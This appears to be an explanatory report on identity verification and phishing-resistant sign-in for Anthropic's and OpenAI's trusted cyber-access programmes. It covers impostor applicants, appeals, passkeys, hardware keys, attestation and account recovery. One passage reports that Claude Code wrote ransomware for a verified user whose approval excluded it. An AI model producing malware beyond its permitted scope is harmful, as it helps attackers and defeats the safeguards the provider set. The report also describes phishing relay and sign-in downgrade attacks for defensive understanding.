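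For Anthropic's Defense Access, an organisation needs only the business check, a description of its security work and a statement that it has certain security controls. Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, requires evidence that the applicant already does such work. Some of this evidence involves CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence Anthropic asks for |
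|---|---|
| In-house red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to test them) | Proof of a security programme, such as an outside audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months; the team's name, lead and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of: certified testers, published work, or a redacted test report |
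| Security or testing firm | One of: authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams; a recent credit for finding a CVE; or a recognised testing accreditation |
| Smaller firm with none of those | All of: registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with offensive security certificates; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
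| Government red team | The team's name, lead and rough size; the same confirmation about approval of tests; and one of: certified testers, published work, or a redacted test report |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up, such as an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough. By that standard, the smaller firms' evidence is the weakest. An impostor can make up a redacted test report, ask an accomplice for a client reference, and register a company a year before applying. The two certified testers are harder to invent, although an impostor could use the names of real ones. A reviewer can still turn down an application that meets the conditions in a table row if the evidence looks too weak.

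Anthropic can't check the promise about approving tests when it decides on the application, because those tests haven't happened yet.

### Grounds for refusal

An applicant can prove its identity and still be refused. In October 2026 Anthropic listed five considerations for judging applicants. An organisation might fail because its main business isn't defensive, or because Anthropic can't confirm who it is and what it does. Anthropic also considered the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since those organisations might pass the capabilities on. It set stricter requirements for higher tiers.

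In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI announced additional steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. It didn't name these entities or jurisdictions or explain how it identifies them. Its terms for organisations forbid helping sanctioned entities and known malicious hackers, which presumably covers some of the high-risk entities. For everyone else, the help pages say only that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

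### What a pass establishes

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define three identity assurance levels, which rate how much an identity check proves. At level 1, the organisation running the check compares the applicant's basic details with credible records and takes some steps to link those details to the applicant. Level 2 requires more or stronger evidence and a stricter comparison between the evidence and the applicant. At level 3, a trained agent deals directly with the applicant in a supervised session on site, and the organisation collects a biometric sample such as a facial image or fingerprint.

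NIST wrote the guidelines for people who use government systems, so they don't bind AI companies, but they help gauge how rigorous the companies' checks are. A check that an applicant completes at home with a phone can't reach level 3. A physical document and a live selfie look most like level 2, but whether they qualify depends on which records Persona consults and how it tests the document. Neither company's guidance gives those details or names a level.

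Even a level 3 check would support only the conclusions that the document is genuine, that it belongs to the person who presented it, and that this person controlled the account on the day of the check. It would not show what the person intends to do, whether they have permission to test a given system, or who will be using the account next month. OpenAI partly accounts for changes over time by requiring people to verify their identity again if they lose approval because they turned off the required account security. This makes sense because someone else could have gained access in the meantime.

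Verifying names still helps the company enforce bans, because a banned user needs another person's passport to return, rather than just a new email address. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the checks to deter some hackers and make activity easier to trace. The checks are less of a deterrent to people who use someone else's identity.

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, shows that passing an identity check does little to limit what a user does next. Helton, who writes about red team work, joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026 within a few days of applying. His approval excluded ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for payment, but Claude Code wrote some for him anyway. He called the verification process not exactly robust. His test came before Anthropic introduced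 its three tiers, and the safeguards were at least as much at fault as the identity check, which had correctly established who he was.

### Impostors with convincing papers

Employers have more experience than AI companies with determined applicants who use false names. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The operative passed four video interviews, and the background check found nothing wrong because the operative had used a real American's stolen identity. The photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the laptop it had sent the operative began loading malware, and reported that it had lost no data.

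The scheme has grown since then. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, North Korean IT workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, an increase of 220%. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) describes the 320 as incidents CrowdStrike had investigated, and adds that the workers often take the identities of real people, including dead US citizens. According to Samaa TV, CrowdStrike attributed 47% of state-backed activity against the technology sector between April 2025 and May 2026 to the group behind many of these fake workers. None of these figures measures how many impostors identity checks turned away, so we can't use them to judge how well such checks work.

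The impostors' methods test different parts of the check. ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* describes operatives who combine stolen passports and driving licences with deepfakes, AI-generated faces that move in real time. A liveness check is meant to catch deepfakes, but whether it does depends on Persona's detection keeping up with them.

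Better detection won't help against a willing accomplice. Research by the security companies Flare and IBM X-Force, described in BriefGlance's *Flare and IBM X-Force Expose North Korea’s IT Worker Fraud Infrastructure* (2026), found that Western collaborators lent North Korean workers their identities and completed the hiring paperwork for them. An accomplice has a genuine passport and a matching face. If one applied for trusted access, Persona could verify them correctly and approve an account that they then hand over.

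Business registration has the same limit. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* describes a man who helped North Korean workers by founding several companies, including technology and aviation firms. The companies looked legitimate on paper but mainly laundered the workers' salaries. A registration number would have confirmed that each company existed, but not revealed what it was used for.

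These operatives were mostly after wages, and none of the reports describes one applying to a trusted access programme. But getting through an application might be easier than keeping a job, because the impostor has to convince people once instead of every working day. An operative could also skip the application by getting hired at an organisation that already has access. For its higher tiers, Anthropic lets organisations add only members of the team named in the application, but it leaves background checks on those people to the employer. Chukwu (2026) argues in *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* that companies hiring remote IT staff should treat identity verification as a security control, not only a human resources task. That advice matters more for a company whose new employee may receive a less restricted model.

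### When the check fails honest people

In August 2026, some individual Daybreak Blue users lost their access. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and asked them to reapply under its current requirements, without promising to restore their access.

OpenAI hasn't said what the fault was or how many people it affected. The company removed access after correcting it, so the process had probably approved people without checking them properly. If so, some accounts had reduced safeguards for weeks before OpenAI noticed.

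A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), describes how the correction affected users. One lost access without an email after using Daybreak Blue for more than a month. Support blamed the technical issue and told the user to reapply. The new application produced a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with support and never learned the reason. These are unconfirmed complaints from people who were refused, and some of the refusals may have been right. But the message doesn't distinguish a failed identity check from ineligibility, so an honest applicant can't tell whether a better photo would help.

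If impostors are rare, even an accurate check will refuse more honest applicants than impostors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 are impostors. A check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants would stop 9 impostors and turn away about 200 honest people, so about 96% of the people it refused would be honest. A stricter check might catch all 10 impostors but wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, turning away about 300 more honest people to stop one more impostor. That could be worthwhile for a tier that offers exploits against power grids, but it is much harder to justify for one that mainly helps people read logs.

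Appeals can therefore do a lot of good, and the companies handle them differently. Anthropic allows several attempts, invites people who still can't verify to contact it, and can look at the records Persona holds when it reviews an appeal. Organisations and individuals turned down for its cyber programme can reapply after seven days. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. One security argument for this approach, which OpenAI doesn't make itself, is that an impostor could otherwise try to talk a support agent into an exception. A separate team that reviews the original evidence would be harder to fool than a support agent in a chat, and would give honest applicants a way to correct mistakes.

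### How far the comparison with banks goes

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to find out who their customers are. Helton divides these rules into three parts and finds a counterpart to each in Anthropic's programme. A bank confirms the identity of everyone who opens an account, as Anthropic does with applicants. It learns what is normal for a customer so that it can spot unusual activity, which Helton compares to the blocking of suspicious requests. It also looks more closely at high-risk customers, who for an AI company include people who do offensive security work.

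The comparison with banks is useful because it shows that an identity check is the start of a process. A bank that checked passports but ignored its customers' transactions would catch few money launderers. But several differences between the two businesses make the AI company's job harder.

American banks face legal liability if they ignore what criminal customers do with their money, while OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own programmes and can change the standards when they like. Helton is unsure whether the checks exist for safety or to protect the companies in court, and expects the first lawsuit to show whether the checks offer any protection.

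A bank also has better information than an AI company about what its customers do. A transfer has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and another bank has usually checked the recipient. When a user asks for an exploit, the AI company sees the request but generally doesn't know who owns the target system, and the owner is best placed to say whether the work is authorised. A bank can also sometimes freeze or recover money, while an AI company can't take back an exploit that a customer has copied.

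The same impostors have also got into the financial system despite the rules. The front companies that DomainTools describes handled salaries, so they presumably had bank accounts. An AI company that copied banks' checks exactly should expect some false customers to get through.

### Who gets left out

When Anthropic began asking for identity documents in April 2026, users first complained about privacy. TechRadar reported that some feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, and does not train models on it. Persona holds the documents and selfies, which Anthropic can view but says it does not copy. This leaves fewer places to steal them from, but makes Persona a more attractive target. Its records could help a hostile government identify people who do advanced security research,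 and those people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

The checks also cause trouble for researchers who publish under a pseudonym, as many in the field do. Anthropic asks that the name on an applicant's evidence match the person it is verifying. A researcher whose best work appears under another name may have to link the two names for Anthropic or leave that work out.

Forrester points out that people who dislike the checks can switch to a provider that doesn't require them or run a model themselves. It considers strong identity checks reasonable for high-risk uses but unnecessary for simple questions. Both companies' cyber programmes fit that distinction fairly well, since people can do ordinary secure coding without joining.

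Applicants in excluded countries have fewer options, because nothing they submit can change where they live. Anthropic's concern about compelled access is serious, because honest staff offer little protection if a government can order a security company to hand over its account. But the rule also shuts out hospitals and small firms that no government is likely to target. OpenAI's refusal to name its high-risk jurisdictions makes this worse, since defenders there can't plan around a restriction they don't know about. Defenders in countries with access also face a risk. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* warns that European companies whose best defences depend on such a programme will also depend on an outside supplier's rules. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro give all these defenders a partial alternative, if they can afford to run a large model and don't need the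 newest capabilities.

Independent researchers have a stronger complaint than most, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing and exploit development, although OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception. Doubt about applicants' identities can't be the main reason for this restriction. A freelancer shows Persona her own passport, while an employee at an approved company may get access from an administrator without showing the AI company any proof of identity.

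The more likely reason is that a freelancer has no employer. An organisation can investigate its staff, control their devices, notice when a colleague behaves strangely and pay damages if something goes wrong. These are real safeguards that an AI company can't easily provide from outside, but relying on them favours large firms over people who have spent years finding serious vulnerabilities on their own.

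Some freelancers may be able to get around the rule by registering a company. Anthropic's conditions for testing firms set no minimum size, and a firm can meet them with a recent CVE credit in its own name. A one-person firm would still need an Enterprise or API account and have to state that it controls its devices and runs background checks on its staff. The owner could truthfully say she had run a background check on herself, but Anthropic would gain none of the outside supervision that an employer provides.

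## Signing in with passkeys and hardware security keys

Once an AI company has approved an applicant, the sign-in has to keep everyone else out of the account. Passwords do this badly because anyone who learns one can use it from any computer. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) describes passwords as one of the easiest ways to break into AI accounts, and mentions a collection of allegedly stolen logins for 20 million ChatGPT accounts.

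Many services ask for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a six-digit code from a phone app or a text message. The code stops a criminal who bought the password in a list, but it does little against one who gets the owner to type both the password and the code into a fake website, because the criminal can immediately use them on the real site. Passkeys prevent this attack because they are cryptographic credentials that work only with the site they were made for.

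### How a fake site relays a code

Suppose Mara, the researcher in the invented case, still signed in with a password and a code from an app, and an attacker sent her a link to a copy of the login page whose address differed from the real one by one letter.

1. Mara types her password into the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it to the real site.
2. The real site accepts the password and asks for a code. The fake page shows Mara the same request.
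3. Mara types the code, and the attacker's server forwards it within seconds.
4. The real site accepts the code and sends a session token to the computer that signed in, which is the attacker's.

The usual protections for codes guard against guessing and reuse. NIST tells sites to allow at most 100 wrong attempts in a row. With a million possible codes, a guesser has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST also tells sites to accept each code only once. These rules don't stop the relay, because it submits the right code once, before it expires. A prompt that asks the owner to tap "approve" on her phone has much the same weakness. Mara is expecting a prompt, so she approves the sign-in that the attacker started.

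NIST does not count a sign-in method as phishing-resistant if the user has to type in a code, because nothing ties the code to a particular session. Its definition requires the sign-in protocol itself to keep usable secrets from an impostor site, "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". So training Mara to read addresses more carefully may help her, but it can't make a code phishing-resistant.

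### How a passkey works

A passkey consists of two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays with the user, and the website stores the public key. The private key is used to sign data, and the public key can be used to check a signature but not to create one, so a thief who copies the website's database of public keys can't use them to sign in.

The procedure comes from WebAuthn, a standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its third version became an official web standard in 2026, according to CADE Project's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard*. The device or program that holds the private key is called an authenticator. It might be a phone, a password manager or a hardware security key, which is a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone.

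To register a passkey, Mara first signs in some other way and opens her security settings.

1. The site sends her browser a challenge, which is a long random number, together with the site's domain name and an identifier for her account.
2. The browser checks that the domain name matches the page she is on, then passes the request to the authenticator.
3. Mara approves it by touching the key, entering a PIN or using her fingerprint.
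4. The authenticator creates a new key pair for this site and account, and keeps the private key.
5. The browser returns the public key, and the site stores it with her account.

When Mara signs in later, the site checks that she still has the private key:

1. The site sends a fresh challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that is asking.
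3. The authenticator looks for a private key made for that site and asks Mara to approve its use.
4. The authenticator signs the browser's record along with some data of its own, including a fingerprint of the site's domain name.
5. The site checks the record, the authenticator's data and the signature.

In symbols, the signature is:

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

Here C is the browser's record, A is the authenticator's data, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of C changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches.

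W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) lists what the site must verify. The challenge in C must be the one the site just sent, which stops an attacker from replaying an old signature. The address in C must be one the site expects, and the domain fingerprint in A must be the site's own. A must also show that someone was present to approve the request. The signature must match the public key on file.

The relay fails at the second and third steps of signing in. Mara's browser uses the address it actually connected to, even if she believes she is on the real site. If the fake page requests the real site's passkey, the browser refuses because the page isn't part of that site. If it requests a passkey for its own address, Mara has none. The attacker could persuade her to create one, but the real site would have no matching public key. If he wrote the real address into the browser's record after she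 signed it, the signature check would fail. He also can't talk Mara into handing over a code, because she has none to give.

This protection depends on the browser reporting the address correctly, so malware that has taken control of the browser can defeat it. It also depends on the domain name, and NIST notes that an attacker with a fraudulently issued certificate for the real site's name could impersonate the site more convincingly. An alternative called channel binding, used by the US government's staff identity cards, also signs details of the encrypted connection, so a signature relayed over a different connection fails. NIST considers channel binding more secure but accepts both methods as phishing-resistant. With either method, the site issues a session token after Mara signs in, and an attacker can steal that token separately.

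### What happened in real attacks

One of the largest public comparisons of sign-in methods is now old. For *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, at Google and New York University, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asks for extra proof when a sign-in looks suspicious, and the researchers measured how often each kind of proof kept the hijacker out. Google's summary of the research gave these results for proofs that involve a device:

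| Extra proof | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for trusted users, since anyone who wants a particular researcher's account will probably put some effort into getting it. Text-message codes stopped all the automated attacks but let through about a quarter of the targeted ones.

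The 100% figure for security keys is uncertain. Google reported that nobody who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study, but few people used them, and those who did were probably more careful than average. When researchers observe no failures among n people, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For example, no failures among 3,000 people would be consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The way security keys work also gives a reason to expect relays to fail every time.

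The choice of method appears to matter less in Microsoft's figures. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues examined business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires at least two kinds of proof, reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Dedicated apps did better than text messages, but both were far better than a password alone.

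These numbers describe the average attack, which is crude. According to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, mostly large-scale guessing. Almost any second factor stops those. A 99.22% reduction still leaves about 8 compromises for every 1,000 that would have happened without MFA, and relays can account for some of them. A trusted user who attracts a patient attacker is more likely than a typical office worker to suffer one of these remaining compromises.

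In a phishing campaign in the summer of 2022, attackers texted employees of several technology companies links to copies of their employers' login pages. Some employees at Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, entered their credentials. The attackers got into Twilio's internal systems and accessed the data of 209 customers, by the company's final count.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, faced a very similar attack at about the same time. By its own account, at least 76 employees got the messages within a minute, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The page was built to collect a one-time code next and pass everything to the attackers immediately. But Cloudflare's staff signed in with hardware security keys, so they had no code to enter, and the attackers' attempts to log in with the stolen passwords failed.

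The two companies differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But about 4% of the known recipients at Cloudflare gave up their passwords, and the company still kept the intruders out.

None of this evidence comes from trusted access programmes. OpenAI hasn't published how many trusted accounts attackers took over before or after it required stronger sign-in, so nobody outside the company can measure the requirement's effect.

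### When the site still accepts a password

An attacker who can't relay a passkey can try to get the user to sign in another way. In August 2025 the security company Proofpoint demonstrated this against Microsoft's business login service. Its relay made the victim's browser appear not to support passkeys, so the real site offered other sign-in methods. The relay then captured the password, the code and the resulting session. Proofpoint said it hadn't seen criminals use the technique, perhaps because so many accounts still have no passkey to get around.

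The attack leaves the passkey intact and exploits a weaker sign-in method that the account also accepts. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) points out that many services let users add a passkey but leave the password working. Users of these services gain convenience, and some protection when they use the passkey, but an attacker can still target the password. OpenAI offers "Try another method" to people with passkeys on ordinary accounts.

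OpenAI requires individual trusted users to turn on Advanced Account Security. This setting disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page. A fake site could still collect Mara's old password by showing a false message that her passkey wasn't working, but the password would no longer open her account. If she turns the setting off, passwords and codes work again alongside her passkeys. OpenAI therefore has good reason to withdraw trusted access from users who turn the setting off, even if they still own a hardware key.

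Some reports of passkey failures turn out to be wrong. In July 2025 the security company Expel reported that attackers had got into an account by abusing cross-device sign-in, in which a user scans a QR code on a computer with the phone that holds the passkey. The attackers had stolen the victim's password and relayed the QR code to a fake page. Expel later corrected its report because the evidence showed only that the attackers had passed the password step. A properly built system also requires the phone to be near the computer being signed in to, usually by checking for a Bluetooth signal, and the attackers' computer was somewhere else.

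A more basic way around a passkey is for an attacker to get into the account by a weaker route and register their own authenticator. If the account allows this, the attacker would have a phishing-resistant way back in. Advanced Account Security signs the user out of every device after setup, which should remove an intruder who is already signed in. It makes sense for the user to check the list of registered passkeys at the same time and delete any they don't recognise.

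### Synced passkeys and hardware keys

Most people's passkeys are synced, meaning that a service run by Apple, Google or a password manager copies the private key to the user's other devices. Someone who loses a phone can then still sign in from a laptop. This convenience has probably helped passkeys spread. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, counts three billion in use.

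A hardware security key creates the private key inside its own chip and never releases it. The laptop sends the device data to sign and gets back only a signature. Malware on the laptop can't copy the private key, and it can't use the private key without someone touching the device each time.

Both kinds resist phishing equally well, since the browser ties both to the site's address. They differ in what happens when an attacker goes after the copies. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* lists the main risks:

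- An attacker may get into the cloud account that stores the passkeys, for example by abusing its recovery process.
- An attacker may break into the syncing service itself, although encrypting the keys so that the provider can't read them limits the damage.
- The user may share a passkey with someone else, which some services make easy on purpose.

Even without a password, Mara's ChatGPT account could therefore still depend on the security of her Apple or Google account. If a text message is enough to recover that account, an attacker may be able to use it to reach her synced passkeys, unless Apple or Google also protects them with a secret only she knows.

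Two people can share a hardware key, but only one of them can have it at a time. If they share a synced passkey instead, each has a copy and can sign in at any time.

One of the two hardware key models that OpenAI and the manufacturer Yubico sell together is designed to stay in a laptop's USB port. It works well against a remote attacker, who can't touch it, but someone who steals the laptop gets the key too. A PIN on the key reduces this risk. NIST allows at most ten wrong attempts before the key locks, so a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit one.

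Researchers have also copied private keys from hardware designed to prevent copying. In September 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed that it could clone many YubiKeys by measuring the electromagnetic signals their chips gave off during calculations. The researchers needed to have the physical key and open its case, and their equipment cost about €11,000. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, had already fixed the flaw in newer keys, but owners can't update the software on old ones. A thief who wanted access to a freelancer's AI account would nearly always have easier ways to get it.

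Some authenticators keep a counter that rises with each signature, which can help a website detect copied keys. The site compares the counter with the last value it recorded. If the counter has not risen, two copies of the key may be in use. W3C calls this a signal and not proof, because a faulty device can produce the same result.

### How a key proves its model

A website that requires hardware keys has to be able to recognise them. Every passkey sign-in includes two flags, one showing whether the private key can be backed up and the other showing whether it has been. These flags distinguish synced passkeys from keys that stay on one device, but the authenticator sets them, so a software authenticator written to deceive could set them to anything.

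Key attestation gives the site stronger evidence. The manufacturer installs a separate attestation key in each device, along with a certificate that identifies the model. When Mara registers the device, it uses the attestation key to sign data that includes her new public key. The site checks the signature and confirms that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts. It can then look up the model in a database of certified products and reject devices that don't meet its standard. Some certificates also give the version of the device's internal software, so a site could refuse YubiKeys old enough to be vulnerable to NinjaLab's attack.

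The value of attestation became clearer in August 2025, when researchers from the browser security company SquareX presented an attack at the DEF CON hacking conference. A malicious browser extension intercepted the registration of a passkey and substituted a key pair that the attacker had generated. The website stored the attacker's public key, and the user noticed nothing unusual. A site that required attestation would have rejected the substitute, because the attacker had no manufacturer's key to sign it with. Critics of the research said that a user with malware in their browser is already compromised, which is largely true, since the extension could also have taken over the session.

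Attestation describes the device at registration. Like an identity check, it gives no information about who will be using the account a month later.

NIST recommends attestation for the government's own staff but warns against requiring it for the general public. Many consumer passkeys don't provide it, and people whose passkeys were refused would probably fall back on text-message codes, which are less secure. The warning applies less to a trusted access programme because its users work in security and are relatively few, and OpenAI has already disabled text-message codes for them. Someone who can't provide a suitable key loses the extra access instead.

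### Where these methods fall on NIST's scale

NIST rates sign-in methods separately from identity checks. *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of its standard SP 800-63B-4, sets the requirements for three levels, AAL1 to AAL3. AAL1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors, and the site must offer at least one phishing-resistant option, though members of the public don't have to choose it. Federal agencies must require their own staff and contractors to use one. AAL3 requires everyone to use a phishing-resistant method with a private key that can't leave its protected hardware.

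| Method | What a relaying fake site gets | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The password | AAL1 |
| Password and one-time code | Both, and a working session | AAL2 |
| Synced passkey, unlocked with a PIN or fingerprint | Nothing it can use | AAL2 |
| Hardware security key, unlocked with a PIN or fingerprint | Nothing it can use | AAL3, if the key meets a US government standard for cryptography |

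AAL2 includes both the sign-in method that intruders got past at Twilio and synced passkeys, which would have stopped them. A company that promises only "AAL2" or "multi-factor authentication", rather than "phishing-resistant" authentication, may therefore still have users who can be phished.

An authenticator doesn't have to be a separate device to reach AAL3. NIST's *Change Log* records that the current version requires a key that can't be exported, where earlier ones required a hardware-based authenticator. A protected chip inside a laptop can meet that requirement if it keeps the key from being synced. OpenAI's rule is narrower and excludes passkeys stored on a phone or computer.

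### How OpenAI's requirement changed

OpenAI announced Advanced Account Security on 30 April 2026 as an option for anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. From 1 June, it was compulsory for individuals in Trusted Access for Cyber who used OpenAI's most capable and permissive models. OpenAI ruled out passwords for these users but allowed any passkeys, including ones synced through the cloud. Instead of using Advanced Account Security, organisations could state that their own login systems used phishing-resistant authentication.

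In July the company went further, requiring individual members to use a passkey on a hardware key by 1 September or return to the ordinary level of model access. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the change on 12 July. Yubico, which sells the keys, argued in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that the change would disrupt criminals who create, check and resell compromised accounts. Synced passkeys would already have stopped most phishing. Hardware keys add protection against copying and casual sharing, which is a smaller improvement than the move away from passwords.

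The sources give different dates for the start of the hardware requirement. The August version of OpenAI's help page listed 1 September, and on that day Yubico (2026) announced that the mandate had begun for all members of the programme. But a later version of the help page gives existing individual users until 1 October. The dates would be consistent if new applicants had to comply in September and existing users got another month, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Yubico's claim that the mandate covered all members was also too broad, because organisations follow a separate process.

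By November OpenAI had replaced the general request for a physical key with a more exact specification. An individual with trusted access now needs:

- a paid plan that qualifies, with Advanced Account Security turned on
- two secure sign-in methods, including one that works across devices
- at least one physical security key with current certification under FIDO2, the FIDO Alliance's standard for such keys
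- a private key that can't be copied off that device
- key attestation when registering it, so that OpenAI can verify the model

OpenAI advises users to look up a security key's exact model in the FIDO Alliance's directory before buying it. It says the TrustKey T110 and T120 don't currently qualify. During registration, the browser may ask permission to share the key's details with OpenAI, and users who refuse will fail the check.

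A user who removes their last qualifying key can lose trusted access, as can one who turns off Advanced Account Security. They keep their ChatGPT account and conversations but have to reapply for trusted access. A user who loses a key but has another working sign-in method can sign in and register a replacement. A user who has lost every method needs one of the recovery keys saved during setup.

The specification has a significant gap because OpenAI's rule requires a trusted user to own a hardware key but not to use it for every sign-in. The second sign-in method can be a synced passkey, and users can keep signing in with it. An attacker who obtains that passkey can therefore sign in without the hardware key.

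A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p₁ be the yearly chance that an attacker defeats the hardware key and p₂ the chance for the synced passkey. If the two are independent, then:

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With invented risks of 0.001% for the hardware key and 0.1% for the synced passkey, an account that accepts either has a total risk of about 0.101%. This is slightly higher than with the synced passkey alone, because an attacker can also target the hardware key. With two hardware keys and no other passkey, the risk would be about 0.002%, roughly fifty times lower.

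OpenAI could require the hardware key whenever someone turns on reduced safeguards, and accept any passkey for ordinary use. The likely objection is that people who work on several devices would have to carry the key with them. That seems a small inconvenience for access to the more dangerous capabilities. But individuals mostly have Daybreak Blue, and a synced passkey may be secure enough for someone who uses it to read logs.

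The requirement is also hard for some people to meet. Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that a company manages or that belong to an email domain a company has claimed, but OpenAI says that belonging to a Business workspace doesn't exempt an individual Blue user from the rule. Users affected by both rules have to contact support or apply again from a personal account. Cost and supply may also be problems. OpenAI first offered its discounted pair of YubiKeys in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, and Yubico added ten countries in September. Researchers elsewhere have to find a certified key on their own.

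Signing in with a passkey probably takes less effort than the method it replaces. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), which pools data from large companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, found that 93% of passkey sign-in attempts succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the Alliance promotes passkeys and people who choose them may be more comfortable with technology. But many users did struggle with older methods. In the 2019 Google study, 52% of legitimate users failed when Google asked them for extra proof, though 97% got into their accounts soon afterwards.

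### Anthropic's later deadline

Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant authentication for its Red Team Access and Specialized Access tiers. The Defense Access tier has so far required only multi-factor authentication, which a password and a text-message code can satisfy. Anthropic says it will require phishing-resistant authentication for Defense Access too from 15 December 2026.

| Access | Sign-in requirement | From |
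|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Advanced Account Security, with any passkeys | 1 June 2026, for the most capable models |
| OpenAI, individuals | The same, with at least one certified hardware key | 1 September 2026 as announced; 1 October for existing users on the later help page |
| OpenAI, organisations | Phishing-resistant authentication in the organisation's own login system, as an alternative to Advanced Account Security | 1 June 2026 |
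| Anthropic Defense Access | Any multi-factor authentication, then phishing-resistant authentication | 15 December 2026 for the stronger requirement |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant authentication | Already in force |

Anthropic's rule requires the sign-in to have a particular property but lets users choose the product. A synced passkey would qualify under NIST's definition, so the rule is easier to meet than OpenAI's, and it still blocks the relay attack that one-time codes allow. The delay for Defense Access is harder to justify. Its users can already work with Mythos models under reduced safeguards, and until 15 December an attacker may need only a fake login page to take over one of their accounts.

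The companies also differ in how they confirm that users comply. Key attestation lets OpenAI check an individual's hardware key directly, but it relies on statements from organisations. A bug bounty hunter with Blue access therefore has to prove which model of key she uses, while a company with Red access may only have to state that it complies. Anthropic asks applicants to state that they have the control in place, but its wording is addressed to organisations, so it is unclear what a freelancer would have to show.

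## Account recovery, stolen sessions and flaws in the provider's own login

A hardware security key protects an account only when the provider asks for it. Even while the owner still has the key, an attacker can claim to have lost it and go through account recovery, copy the session token that the provider issues after sign-in, or exploit a flaw in the provider's own login system.

### Recovery as a second way in

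Websites need an account recovery process for people who lose their keys or forget their passwords. Anyone who can complete that process can get into the account, so an attacker has little reason to attack a passkey if recovery is easier to exploit.

Many websites email the owner a password reset link, so anyone who can read her email can take over her account. Others send a code by text message, which makes the account's security depend on the phone company. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the phone company to move the owner's number to a SIM card the criminal holds.

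In January 2024, an attacker took over a phone number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) account on X, reset the account's password, and posted false news that the SEC had approved bitcoin funds. X's support staff had turned off the account's multi-factor authentication in July 2023 at the SEC's request, because SEC staff were having trouble signing in, and it stayed off until after the attack.

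Company help desks can undo strong sign-in in the same way. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleged such a case when it sued Cognizant, its help desk contractor, in July 2025. According to the complaint, someone phoned in August 2023, claimed to be an employee and said they had no password. The agent supplied one without checking who was calling, and also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication. The caller then used the same method on the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security. These are Clorox's allegations, but the complaint quotes transcripts of the calls. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help desk service, not to manage cybersecurity.

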